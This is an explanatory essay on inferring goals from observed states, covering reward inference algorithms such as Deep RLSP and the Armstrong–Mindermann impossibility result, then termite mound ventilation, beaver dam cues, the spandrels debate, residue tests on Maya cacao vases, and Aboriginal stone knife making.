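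AverageFeatures beat the full algorithm at running backward and in the second Hopper test, so simulating the past added nothing there. This is probably because a MuJoCo state includes the velocity of each joint. A snapshot of a running Cheetah therefore contains its speed, and a robot has to run to resemble it.

Balancing the pole did require more than resembling the observed state. AverageFeatures scored 6 out of 1,000 from one state, Deep RLSP averaged 303, and GAIL scored 1,000. The spread of Deep RLSP's scores suggests that one of its three runs nearly succeeded and the other two failed.

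The best evidence for the algorithm comes from two skills that are hard to write down as a reward: balancing on one leg while moving slowly forward, and leaping. Another program had discovered both without supervision. Given one state of the balancing skill, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and hop forward, though the Cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar, and GAIL's Cheetah balanced on its front leg and head but hardly moved. Leaping was harder to infer because a Cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be doing many things, whereas the low velocities in the balancing state show that it isn't halfway through a flip. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to come fairly close to the original leap.

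Lindner and Shah judged these skills by watching videos, after an attempt to measure similarity gave no clear answer. They found that training a policy harder on the inferred reward made the policy worse, and the balancing Cheetah tended to fall or flip forward. The inferred reward therefore did not accurately describe the skill, which matters if the aim is to learn what someone wants and not just to copy how they move.

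The experiments also differ from inferring people's goals from a real room. Cups and chairs are usually at rest, so their velocities provide no evidence of what people want. The "human" and the "robot" were the same simulated body, which allowed the researchers to use the inferred policy directly, but a household robot can't move like its owner. The evidence in the Cheetah experiment was the Cheetah's own posture, while a robot in a kitchen would have to work from objects that several people had moved. Lindner and Shah write that the approach is unlikely to work for real-world robots without better learned models.

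Nobody appears to have published a test of RLSP or Deep RLSP on real human surroundings between 2022 and 2026. The closest successor is *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023), in which Chandra, Chen and colleagues also sample backwards from a single state, with techniques that graphics programs use to trace light from a camera back to a lamp. They consider RLSP highly sensitive to the assumed number of steps, so their algorithm covers pasts of every length. It also allows for people observed halfway through a task.

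Their tests include gridworlds and a table of letter blocks left by someone who was spelling a word when a fire alarm went off. The algorithm infers the word and which blocks the person touched. Its estimates correlated well with the judgements of 200 people. The blocks are more like the traces people leave in a home than the Cheetah is, but the simulated person has just one goal, and the algorithm checks every candidate goal in turn.

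### An observed state as a choice

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would mostly stand still, as in Alice's room. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". He proposes that the robot treat what it learns from the state as a starting belief about what the person wants, and revise it through further interaction.

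That requires a common way to interpret very different kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating every kind as a choice. The robot needs to know which options the person had, and a *grounding function* ψ that translates each option into behaviour it can score. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′

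This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone compares two video clips, the options are the two clips. If someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the movements they could have made. If someone switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

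When the robot observes a state, the person's options are all the states they could have left the room in. The grounding function maps each state to all the histories that end in it, weighted equally, and the robot scores the state by the average reward of those histories. The original algorithm instead adds up the histories' probabilities, so high-reward histories count for much more.

The choice model and RLSP can give very different answers. Suppose ten histories lead to a tidy room, one worth 10 points to the room's owner and nine worth nothing. Ten others lead to an untidy room, each worth 1 point. Both sets average 1 point, so the choice model treats the two rooms as equally likely. If all the histories start from the same place and each action has only one possible outcome, RLSP makes the tidy room about 800 times more likely, because a fairly sensible person would have found the one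 good route. RLSP's answer seems more plausible here. The choice model is attractive because it lets the robot combine evidence from a state, a demonstration and a correction by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward is fixed.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot never observes an implicit set of options and may get it wrong. The risk of error is greatest when people had little choice, as a later section on compulsion describes.

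### The same behaviour from opposite wants

RLSP, Deep RLSP and the choice model all assume that people usually choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Two very different people can produce the same one:

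Wants the vase whole, and always takes the best action: walks around the vase.

Wants the vase broken, and always takes the worst action: walks around the vase.

This works for any person. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the wants and the competence leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every reward function fits any behaviour with a suitable planner. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

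The second person in the example sounds absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the reversed person is hardly more complicated than the original, since the program needs only two extra minus signs.

Some useless explanations are simpler than the truth. In one, the person wants nothing, and the whole behaviour is built into the planner. In another, the person wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. Specifying either takes little more than describing the behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for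 chocolate than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The reversal needs less support because it only requires a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. It is enough to show that a robot can't use simplicity alone to decide whether to protect the vase or smash it.

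The problem also appears in practice. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah described experiments in which a program learned a planner and a reward together without extra information. The pair reproduced the right behaviour, but optimising the learned reward earned about zero on average, as one would expect from a random reward.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they did not learn from observation alone. A robot needs such assumptions too. One is Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the possibility that a person always does the worst thing, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that data from real people differ observably from the data these standard models generate.

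Researchers disagree about how much it matters if the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very slight error can make the inferred reward very wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a similar worst case, but in its experiments the inferred reward improved steadily as the model did. A nearly correct model therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate reward, but improving the model still seems worthwhile.

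### Better models of how people go wrong

One way to improve the model is to include specific errors that people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55 today. But they would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, and then change their mind when the 30th day came.

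In one example, a person sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Over three trips, the person ends up at the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that allows only for random errors infers a preference for donuts. A model that includes discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and gave in to temptation. In a related experiment, people who had seen earlier evidence that the person liked the café also rated temptation as the best explanation.

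This reply assumes that the person's errors are of the kinds on the researchers' list. Even if they are, the person's behaviour may not contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, that it generally doesn't for hyperbolic discounters.

The model could be extended to infer goals from a single final state, because it assigns a probability to every history and an observer could add up the probabilities of those that lead to that state, as RLSP does. But most of the evidence would be gone. The route towards the café pointed to temptation, and a donut box in the kitchen bin doesn't record the route. The box could have been left by someone who loves donuts or by someone who wishes they had walked past the café.

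Marklund and Van Roy (2024) examine false beliefs in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. They ask a person to choose between two short clips of a robot looking for treasure. In one clip, the robot moves left to a dead end. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right one, where the treasure is, may prefer that clip. A program that assumed the person knew the layout would conclude that they like the left edge for its own sake.

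Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = Σ r(state, action) + V(final state)

Here r is what the person wants, and V is how well they expect things to go after the clip ends. The mistake about the edge affects only V, so r stays correct. Separating r from V in the same way would show that a chess player who likes capturing queens wants only to win.

The proof assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences, and that they choose between clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the world. That picture may be false, but their choice has to follow from it, so the assumptions again exclude the person who always does the worst thing.

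This method separates r from V by comparing many pairs of clips, so it does not work with a single final state. The horseshoe over the door looks the same whether its owner likes horseshoes (r) or expects them to bring good luck (V). A robot could find out by offering the owner a choice between luck without a horseshoe and a horseshoe without luck, but it would then be asking the owner rather than inferring the goal from the environment.

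People may also still be learning what they like, as when a film viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each one. One version of the problem assumes only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then predict the best action well by copying the person's last choice in the same situation. But the researchers prove that no method can guarantee accurate estimates of how much the person values each option.

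Their other version assumes the person's choices converge to Boltzmann-rational ones based on correct estimates, which lets the observer recover the values from how often the person picks each option. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) takes a similar approach under stricter conditions, since the observer must know how fast the person learns and see every state and action.

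These guarantees also depend on seeing the sequence of choices. They concern averages over many choices, and a person with no regret in this sense can still occasionally choose badly late in the sequence. A living room contains choices from every stage of its owner's learning. Without dates, a robot can't tell the armchair someone settled on after trying several from the one they bought first and never got round to replacing.

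## Termite mounds and beaver dams: how biologists test what a structure is for

Biologists often have to work out what a structure is for without being able to ask its builder. A termite mound can be several metres high, while the workers that build it are less than a centimetre long and have no plan of the whole. Biologists therefore look to natural selection rather than to a termite's wishes. They ask whether selection favoured mound building because of something the mound does, such as ventilating the nest. They assume that building habits which reduce reproduction tend to die out, whereas the algorithms in the previous two sections assume that people mostly choose what is better for them.

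### Every change, or only the useful ones

Evolutionary biologists have traditionally treated the environment as a set of problems that organisms evolve to solve. George Williams wrote that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa" (quoted in Laland and Sterelny, 2006). Richard Lewontin objected that organisms also change the environments they adapt to. John Odling-Smee named this process *niche construction*, and he developed the idea with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman in a 2003 book. They define a population's niche as the sum of the selection pressures on it. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) explains that organisms change those pressures when they build a nest, but also when they cast shade or move to a new habitat.

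Richard Dawkins had proposed a narrower idea in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the traits that its genes help to produce, and biologists usually apply the word only to the body and its behaviour. Dawkins counts a beaver's dam as part of its phenotype, just like its teeth, because genes that led beavers to build better dams left more copies of themselves through the dams' effects. He excludes any effect that makes no difference to the success of the genes responsible for it.

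Niche construction and the extended phenotype therefore treat by-products differently. Snails in the Negev desert eat lichen that grows under the surface of limestone, and they have to swallow the rock to get at it. *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2005) reports that the snails excrete about a tonne of rock per hectare each year, and that the resulting soil affects the whole desert ecosystem. This is niche construction, but the soil isn't part of the snail's extended phenotype, because selection favoured eating lichen and the soil is only a consequence.

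Critics think the broad definition covers too much. *The Niche Construction Perspective*, which Laland wrote with four sceptics, including Scott-Phillips, points out that even the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal counts as niche construction under this definition. The paper also quotes Dawkins's view that biologists should abandon the phrase "forthwith". Both sides agree that organisms change their surroundings, but they disagree about whether evolutionary theory has to change as a result.

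An observer trying to infer what a structure is for needs the narrower category, but the size of a change is a poor guide to it. The snails' largest effect on the desert is the soil, while their eating of lichen has trivial ecological consequences. Organisation is a better guide because, as the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues and Laland and his co-authors accept, selection can refine an adaptation in a way that it can't refine a mere effect. This is why a weaverbird's nest has a complex structure that a heap of waste lacks.

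Organisms also make changes that harm themselves. Parasites competing for the same host can kill it sooner, which destroys the environment they live in. Researchers call niche construction *negative* if it reduces the builder's own *fitness*, roughly its expected reproductive success. Laland expects most niche construction to help the builder in the short term, because a species whose activities mostly harmed it would not last. But the effects can build up and become harmful over generations. The sceptics in *The Niche Construction Perspective* see no general reason why changes should help more often than they harm. On either view, a lasting feature may be bad for the animals that now live with it.

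Those animals may not have made it, either. Peat can persist for hundreds or thousands of years after the moss that formed it has died, and a beaver's dam can outlast the beaver. In *ecological inheritance*, later organisms, whether or not they are related to the builders, live in an environment that earlier ones changed and face the selection pressures that come with it. A later section covers structures that people inherit in a similar way.

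Ecological inheritance also means that inhabitants can evolve to fit a structure. After some human populations took up dairy farming, genes that let adults digest milk spread among them. So unless an observer knows which came first, a good match between inhabitants and their surroundings is weak evidence that anyone shaped the surroundings to suit them.

### What moves the air in a termite mound

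Many African and Asian termites grow fungus for food in an underground nest and build a mound on top. Few termites live in the mound itself, which contains a network of tunnels much wider than a termite. The termites and the fungus use up oxygen and produce carbon dioxide. Gas would take about four days to spread two metres by diffusion alone, so something else must move the air.

In the 1950s the Swiss zoologist Martin Lüscher proposed that a termite colony's own heat circulates air through the closed mounds of *Macrotermes natalensis*. Warm air would rise from the nest through a central shaft, then cool and sink through channels near the surface, exchanging gas through the porous walls. This would control the nest's temperature and supply it with oxygen. Lüscher calculated that a large colony needs at least 240 litres of oxygen a day, the amount in about 1,200 litres of air. His account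 became a textbook example, although Korb (2003), in *Thermoregulation and ventilation of termite mounds*, notes a lack of critical tests.

J. Scott Turner found evidence against this account in two other species. In 1994 he showed that the nest of *Odontotermes transvaalensis* did not need ventilation to control its temperature. For a study of *Macrotermes michaelseni* published in 2001, he injected a tracer gas into mounds and found that how quickly it cleared varied with the wind outside. He concluded that the mound's main role is to exchange gas, and that changes in the wind push air back and forth through the tunnels.

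A third possibility is that the daily rise and fall in outside temperature moves the air. The three explanations make different predictions:

| What moves the air | Flow in the outer channels | If the colony dies | If there is no wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat from the colony | Down, day and night | Stops | Continues |
| Wind | Back and forth | Continues | Stops |
| Daily temperature swings | Up by day, down at night | Continues | Continues |

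Lüscher and Turner had both inferred the flow from indirect measurements, such as temperature or the concentration of a gas. *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation* (King, Ocko and Mahadevan, 2017) reports direct measurements in *Odontotermes obesus*, a south Asian species whose mounds have hollow buttresses called flutes. Measuring the flow was difficult because the air moves only a few centimetres per second, and termites often attack a foreign object and coat it with mud within ten minutes. The researchers built a probe with three tiny glass beads in a row. A pulse of current warms the middle bead, and the moving air carries more of the warmth to the bead downstream than to the one upstream.

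Researchers measured airflow in 78 flutes of 25 termite mounds near Bangalore. Air rose slowly in the flutes by day and sank faster at night. The thin flutes warm and cool faster than the thick centre of the mound. They are therefore warmer than the centre by day and cooler at night, which reverses the circulation. Wind could not explain this, because even a powerful fan just outside a mound did not cause gusts inside.

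Airflow in an abandoned mound showed the same daily reversal with no colony to heat it, and this is the best evidence against Lüscher's explanation. But this was only one mound, and its flow at night was much weaker than in the live mounds, so a colony's heat may still contribute. The evidence on gas exchange is also limited, because the researchers tracked carbon dioxide in a nest through only one daily cycle. The concentration rose to nearly 6% by day, when the flow was weak, and stayed fairly low at night.

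*Solar powered ventilation of African termite mounds* reports similar measurements in Namibia on mounds built by *M. michaelseni*, the species in which Turner had found an effect of wind. These mounds have no flutes and stand in stronger sun and wind. Across 121 measurements in about 30 mounds, the flow again correlated with the temperature difference between the edge and the centre (0.76). Brief fluctuations were smaller than the average flow 90% of the time, and were clearly linked to wind only when it blew faster than about 3 metres per second. Wind was therefore a secondary influence, at least in the dry season. Turner's results may still hold for other months, since the termites may open extra tunnels to the surface at some times of year.

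The same cause produces different results in different species. In the Namibian mound, carbon dioxide stayed near 5% all day, which suggests that the walls limited gas exchange more than the flow did. In the savannah mounds of *Macrotermes bellicosus* in Ivory Coast, Korb reports that carbon dioxide was low by day and higher at night, the reverse of the pattern near Bangalore.

These measurements show the mound's causal role in ventilating the nest, but they don't establish that termites build mounds for that reason. King and colleagues call the mechanism "very generic", and temperature swings would probably move some air through any large pile of soil with connected tunnels. If termites had piled up the soil just to get it out of the nest, the pile might still have ventilated the nest by accident. The mound's function in the historical sense depends on what selection favoured.

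### Four tests

Korb and Linsenmair's research on *M. bellicosus* comes closer to answering that question. In the open savannah, large colonies build tall mounds with many ridges and relatively thin walls. In the cooler forest along rivers, they build domes with thick walls. Korb hypothesizes that the domes keep heat in but make gas exchange poorer. This is nearly the opposite of the common assumption that a mound has to get rid of the colony's heat. The research illustrates four steps biologists use to test what a structure is for.

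1. *Compare builders in different conditions.* If thick walls keep heat in, they should be more common in cool places, as they are in this species. Comparisons between species are harder to interpret. *Termite mound architecture regulates nest temperature and correlates with species identities* compares closed *M. michaelseni* mounds with the open mounds of *M. subhyalinus*, side by side in the same savannah. The open ones were always cooler. The openings may let heat out, but the two species might also produce different amounts of heat.

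2. *Alter the structure or its surroundings.* When the researchers cut down trees that shaded forest mounds, the termites' mounds became more like those in the savannah, and carbon dioxide levels fell. When they shaded mounds with grass roofs, the nests became cooler. They also compared inhabited mounds with intact, empty ones. The mound structure alone kept the temperature steady, but the nest needed heat from the termites and fungus to reach 30°C, the best temperature for the fungus.

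3. *Measure costs and reproduction.* A costly feature is better evidence than a cheap one, because selection tends to remove costs that bring no benefit. Thick walls slow gas exchange, and the fungus becomes less active as carbon dioxide builds up. Even with thick walls, forest nests average only 28°C, and forest colonies have lower lifetime reproductive success than savannah colonies. That fits the hypothesis, although forest and savannah may differ in other ways that affect reproduction.

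4. *Look for the feature where the supposed benefit is absent.* Ridges help a large colony exchange gas, but a small colony needs little oxygen. Small colonies build plain domes even in the savannah. If they had built ridges too, gas exchange would be a less convincing explanation for the ridges.

Korb also considers a rival explanation for the domes, that forest air may rarely be warm enough to drive circulation through ridges, so the termites would have no use for them. The shape would then have nothing to do with keeping warm. She objects that in that case the termites could have built several large turrets to exchange more gas, as the same species does elsewhere in Ivory Coast. Forest nests also have thicker layers of soil around them, which the rival explanation doesn't predict. Her explanation seems better because it accounts for more of the details, though she developed it partly from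 the same observations that support it.

### Beavers and the sound of running water

The fourth test can mislead, because animals sometimes build where building is useless. In experiments published in 1971, the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young European beavers apart from their parents. When he released them into running water, they built nearly perfect dams on their first attempt, according to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* adds that in still or silent water they burrowed into the mud and showed no interest in building.

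When Wilsson then played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, the beavers built over the speaker, even on a dry concrete floor. In another test, the beavers could see water escaping silently through a clear pipe while the sound came from a speaker elsewhere. They covered the speaker rather than the pipe, according to *How to manipulate a beaver*. These popular accounts differ on whether the piles of mud and sticks counted as dams, but they agree that the beavers built where the sound was.

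The experiments separate the *cue*, which is what an animal responds to, from the *benefit*, which explains why the response evolved. For beavers, the cue is the sound of running water, and the likely benefit is a pond deep enough to keep predators away from the lodge entrance. Water in a stream is usually loudest where it is escaping, so a beaver that piles mud where the noise is loudest will usually mend its dam.

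It is hard to tell from observation alone whether beavers build dams to deepen the water or in response to the sound of it running. They rarely build dams on lakes, but lakes are both quiet and already deep, so their absence there fits either explanation. Wilsson tested the sound and the leak separately, and the beavers responded to the sound.

Beavers did not evolve among loudspeakers, so their behaviour around one is weak evidence about why dam building spread, and it does not show that dams are for covering up noise. Evidence against the pond explanation would have to come from conditions more like those in which beavers evolved. One example would be a finding that wild beavers with dams survive no better than those without.

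An algorithm that inferred a reward function from Wilsson's beavers would probably give a high weight to silence. It would predict their next move well, but it would not reveal what dams are for, because the beavers' behaviour in the experiment depended only on sound. The same may be true of termites. Korb points out that termites can build a mound suited to the local climate without any of them having a blueprint, since simple responses by many individuals can produce a complex structure.

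### Spandrels

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argue that biologists too readily mistake by-products for adaptations. Their main example is St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Resting a dome on round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. They argue that these spaces are a by-product of the construction, and that artists then made use of them for mosaics. The mosaics fit the spaces so well that a visitor might think the architects had designed the building around them.

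Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of splitting an organism into separate traits, inventing a benefit for each, and replacing any explanation that failed with another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs for something, but that use would not explain why the legs were tiny. Their size might have been a by-product of the growth of the head and hind legs.

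Termite research is open to the same objection. In *How the thermal environment shapes the structure of termite mounds*, Fagundes, Ordonez and Yaghoobian (2020) used a computer model to search for the mound shapes that best manage heat while also allowing gas exchange. The results matched the main features of *M. michaelseni* mounds, including a spire that tilts towards the sun. This is evidence that the shape works well, but it might have arisen for another reason. For instance, the tilt could be a by-product of termites building faster on the warmer side.

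In one reply, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), Ernst Mayr accepted much of the criticism of careless work but defended the question "What is it for?", which had led to many discoveries. He argued that biologists should try explanations based on selection first, because they can test these but can hardly prove that a trait arose by chance. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't address Gould and Lewontin's complaint that some biologists never give up on such explanations, because it doesn't tell them when to do so.

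Others reply that careful biologists already made the distinction. Williams separated adaptations from mere effects in 1966, and Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman say they too have criticised colleagues for assuming adaptation too readily. On this view, the paper is a warning against bad practice, and tests like Korb's are the remedy.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the example itself in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that something has to fill the space between the arches, but the builders could have filled it in several ways. They chose a smooth, curved surface, partly because it suited mosaics. His reply usefully separates the gap, which may be unavoidable, from the shape of the surface that fills it, which the builders could choose.

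The same division helps with termite mounds. Some air circulation may be unavoidable in a large mound with tunnels, but flutes are avoidable, since *M. michaelseni* ventilates its mounds without them. So the flutes of *O. obesus* are a better candidate for an adaptation than the circulation itself. *Solar powered ventilation of African termite mounds* leaves open whether the two species build differently as an adaptation to their environments.

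*What is the extension of the extended mind?* notes that the dispute also affects the historical account of function, because Millikan's version relies on selection *for* an effect. In some theoretical models, a by-product spreads without such selection because it changes the environment in a way that favours another trait carried by the same organisms, and spreads along with that trait. Biologists who overlooked this could assign the by-product a function it doesn't have.

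### From selection to intention

The four tests also work on people. Suppose someone sleeps with a noisy fan on, and an observer wants to know whether it is for the cool air or the noise. The observer could check whether people in colder bedrooms do the same, replace the fan with a silent one, see how much the person will pay to run it, and see whether they still use it in winter. Using a silent fan separates the sound from the moving air, much as Wilsson separated the sound from the leak.

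If the person rejects the silent fan and runs the noisy one in January, they probably want the noise. An observer interested in their preferences can stop there, but a biologist would go on to ask how the habit affects reproduction. Evolution may explain why people like sugar, but someone who keeps a jar of sweets on the desk wants sweets and may not want children. A robot that tried to help people reproduce instead of giving them what they want would serve the wrong goal.

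People also respond to some cues only because of what they signal. Someone who pours away sour-smelling milk is trying not to get ill, so a robot that removed only the smell would not help. People can often say whether they care about the cue or the outcome it signals, or show it by what they do when the cue is unreliable. They can also aim at an outcome they have never experienced, as an inventor does, whereas natural selection can favour a structure only for effects that earlier versions had.

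Evidence from survival is the hardest to apply to humans. If animals keep up a burdensome habit for thousands of generations, it probably helps them reproduce, or once did. A human building may last because demolition is expensive, and its owner may love it even if it ruins them. Dawkins does not count a building as part of its architect's extended phenotype, because its design doesn't affect which of the architect's genes spread. Biologists can use fitness to compare the benefits of a mound, a nest and a dam, but human preferences have no such measure independent of what people want. An observer therefore can't conclude from a building's survival that it gives anyone what they want.

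## Maya cacao vases and Aboriginal stone knives: what archaeologists can read from artifacts

Archaeologists study makers who, unlike termites, had intentions in the ordinary sense. Most of those makers are long dead, so archaeologists can't, for example, swap a Maya lord's vase for a similar one and see whether he objects. However, some makers left written labels.

Between about AD 550 and 900, Maya potters in southern Mexico and Central America made tall, straight-sided clay vases for the elite. Many have painted scenes of ritual or palace life and a line of hieroglyphs that translates roughly as "his drinking vessel for cacao", the plant that chocolate comes from. Archaeologists took the text literally and called them chocolate vases. Later tests of what the vases had held cast doubt on that reading.

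### A label without the chocolate

The reading had seemed secure since 1989, when the chemist Jeffrey Hurst and his colleagues found chemical markers of cacao inside a pot from Río Azul in Guatemala that has the word *kakaw* on it twice. But this pot is a lidded storage jar, not a cylindrical vase. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal report that researchers have since tested well over a hundred of the labelled vases and found no cacao markers in any of them. Few researchers had tested the vases before 2007, partly because the Río Azul result seemed to have answered the question.

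Other features of the vases fit poorly with drinking. The insides lack the stains that a liquid would leave as it soaked in or evaporated, and some have vertical scratches and small pits, as though from something dry. The largest vases hold two litres or more, which makes them awkward to drink from. Maya potters did not use kilns, so the clay stayed porous. In a test, newly made cylinders absorbed 20 to 30% of a watery drink. Some owners mended cracked vases by lacing the pieces together, and the mended vases could not hold liquid at all.

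Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A repair shows only what somebody wanted from a vase after it cracked, and the vase may have held many drinks before then. The larger vases may have been big so that people could froth cacao in them. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Drinking Cup of a Classic Maya Noble* describes scenes in Maya art where such a vase stands on the ground while someone pours a cacao drink into it from above. That would explain why a vase 24 centimetres tall has an inscription calling it a ruler's drinking cup. But a vase used this way should still have cacao in its walls.

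The dry contents may have been cacao beans. In this interpretation, the owner scooped the beans out with a bone or wooden tool, which made the vertical scratches, and had them ground into a drink in another vessel. The inscription would then describe what the contents were for. Painted scenes show elites drinking from small vessels with little or no decoration, and chemists have usually found cacao in small, plain vessels. One painted vase from a royal tomb at Tikal still contained visible seed remains.

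A more ambitious version treats the vase as something like a deed, showing its owner's right to cacao. This would explain why people kept vases that leaked, but so would affection for a beautiful heirloom. It is easier to accept the general point that a label need not describe an object literally. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal imagine future archaeologists digging up a "World's Best Mom" mug and wondering whether its owner had won a worldwide competition.

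### When a test finds nothing

A vase without cacao residue may never have held a cacao drink, or the residue may have disappeared. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal accept that burial and contamination affect residues, but they expect porous walls to have kept traces in at least some cases. Cacao residue can last long enough, since Science News' *The Original Cocoa Treat* describes it in Maya pots more than a thousand years older than most of the vases. However, those pots had gone unwashed for two millennia, and excavators and museums usually wash their finds.

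How much we can learn from finding no cacao residue depends on how often residue survives. Suppose, as an invented example, that people regularly drank cacao from the vases, and each vase had a 10% chance of keeping enough residue for a test to detect. The probability that a hundred tests would all find nothing is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance were only 1%, that probability would be 37%. Both figures assume that the vases lost their residue independently. If the same problem affected all the results, such as thorough washing or an insensitive test, testing another hundred vases would add very little evidence.

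A later study gives some reason to worry about the tests. *New light on the use of Theobroma cacao by Late Classic Maya* (Ford, Williams and de Vries, 2022) examined 54 pieces of pottery from houses and civic centres around El Pilar, on the border between Belize and Guatemala. Forty of the pieces came from vases. Cacao contains the related stimulants caffeine, theobromine and theophylline. Researchers had mostly relied on theobromine to identify cacao, but Ford and colleagues used theophylline because they consider cacao its only natural source in the region. Their laser method could detect as little as 52 trillionths of a gram of theophylline, compared with 228 trillionths of a gram of theobromine.

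In their pilot study, 12 of 13 vases tested positive for theophylline. Of the 41 later samples, 18 tested positive, including 14 of 27 vases. None of the 41 had detectable theobromine, so testing only for theobromine with the same equipment would have missed all 18.

These results have problems of their own. Plants that contain all three stimulants have more theobromine than theophylline, so if cacao was the source, most of the theobromine must have disappeared. Ford and colleagues note that the compounds may soak into clay and wash out of it at different rates. The readings were also close to the threshold for a positive result, a theophylline signal of 1.5. Blank samples without any pottery averaged 1.11, and six of the 18 positive samples scored below 2. The study does not directly contradict the earlier negative results, because its pieces came mostly from ordinary houses, whereas many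 of the labelled vases came from elite burials.

Some cylinders held cacao. The Penn Museum's *Finding the Chocolate* describes one with traces of theobromine and caffeine. Thorpe (2024), in *Rare discovery shows the ancient Maya didn't just use tobacco*, reports that researchers looking for cacao in large vessels from El Baúl, Guatemala, found unexpected evidence of tobacco drinks because they had also tested for other substances.

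The scratches and the missing residues together make it doubtful that people regularly drank cacao from the labelled vases. The lack of residue would not be enough on its own, and because dry beans leave little behind, it can't distinguish a vase that held them from one that was always empty. Testing labelled vases and plain cups from the same tombs with the theophylline method would be a better check than another hundred tests of the old kind.

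### The home of someone's tobacco

The label on a small Maya flask in the Library of Congress matches the residue inside. The inscription refers to "the home of his/her tobacco", and in 2012 chemists reported finding nicotine in the flask. Archaeologists had called such flasks poison bottles, medicine bottles or snuff bottles, borrowing some of these names from similar-looking objects in other cultures.

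This agreement is strong evidence because misreading the inscription would not put nicotine in the flask. A modern smoker's hands could contaminate the flask with nicotine, but this is no more likely for a flask labelled for tobacco than for any other. The flask could also have held something else at another time, as the mug on the desk held coffee before it held pens.

The word "home" led researchers to look again at other objects. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal mention flasks shaped like thatched houses, and painted figures wearing flasks around their necks or in their headdresses. The inscription hints at how the Maya thought about tobacco, which the nicotine and the flask's shape could not have done. Archaeologists don't yet know whether only certain substances needed a home.

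### Thirty-five flakes and twelve knives

Most artifacts have no writing on them, and archaeologists have often inferred what makers of stone tools intended from the shapes of the tools. They pay particular attention to *retouch*, the removal of small chips from the edge of a stone flake to reshape or sharpen it. They usually reason that nobody would rework a flake they didn't want, and that if many flakes have the same regular shape, their makers had that shape in mind.

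Hiscock's *Slippery and Billy* (2004) challenges this reasoning with an example from Australia. In 1978, Hiscock watched two Aboriginal elders, Slippery Morton and Billy Dempsey, spend six hours a day for two days making 12 stone knives with resin handles. The details and counts that follow come from AcaWiki's summary of the article.

Dempsey struck flakes from a block of stone, but his position made it hard for him to see whether they were any good, so Morton judged them. They often disagreed and argued until one gave way. Once, they couldn't find the flake they wanted from a particular blow, so they settled for one they had already thrown away.

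The men eventually chose 35 flakes as suitable for handles. Only one of these was retouched, and they passed over 12 other retouched flakes. An archaeologist who found all the flakes and assumed the men wanted the retouched ones would have picked 13, been right about one, and missed the other 34 that the men chose. Retouch might even have been a sign of a poor flake here, if the men reworked flakes that weren't good enough and then gave up on them.

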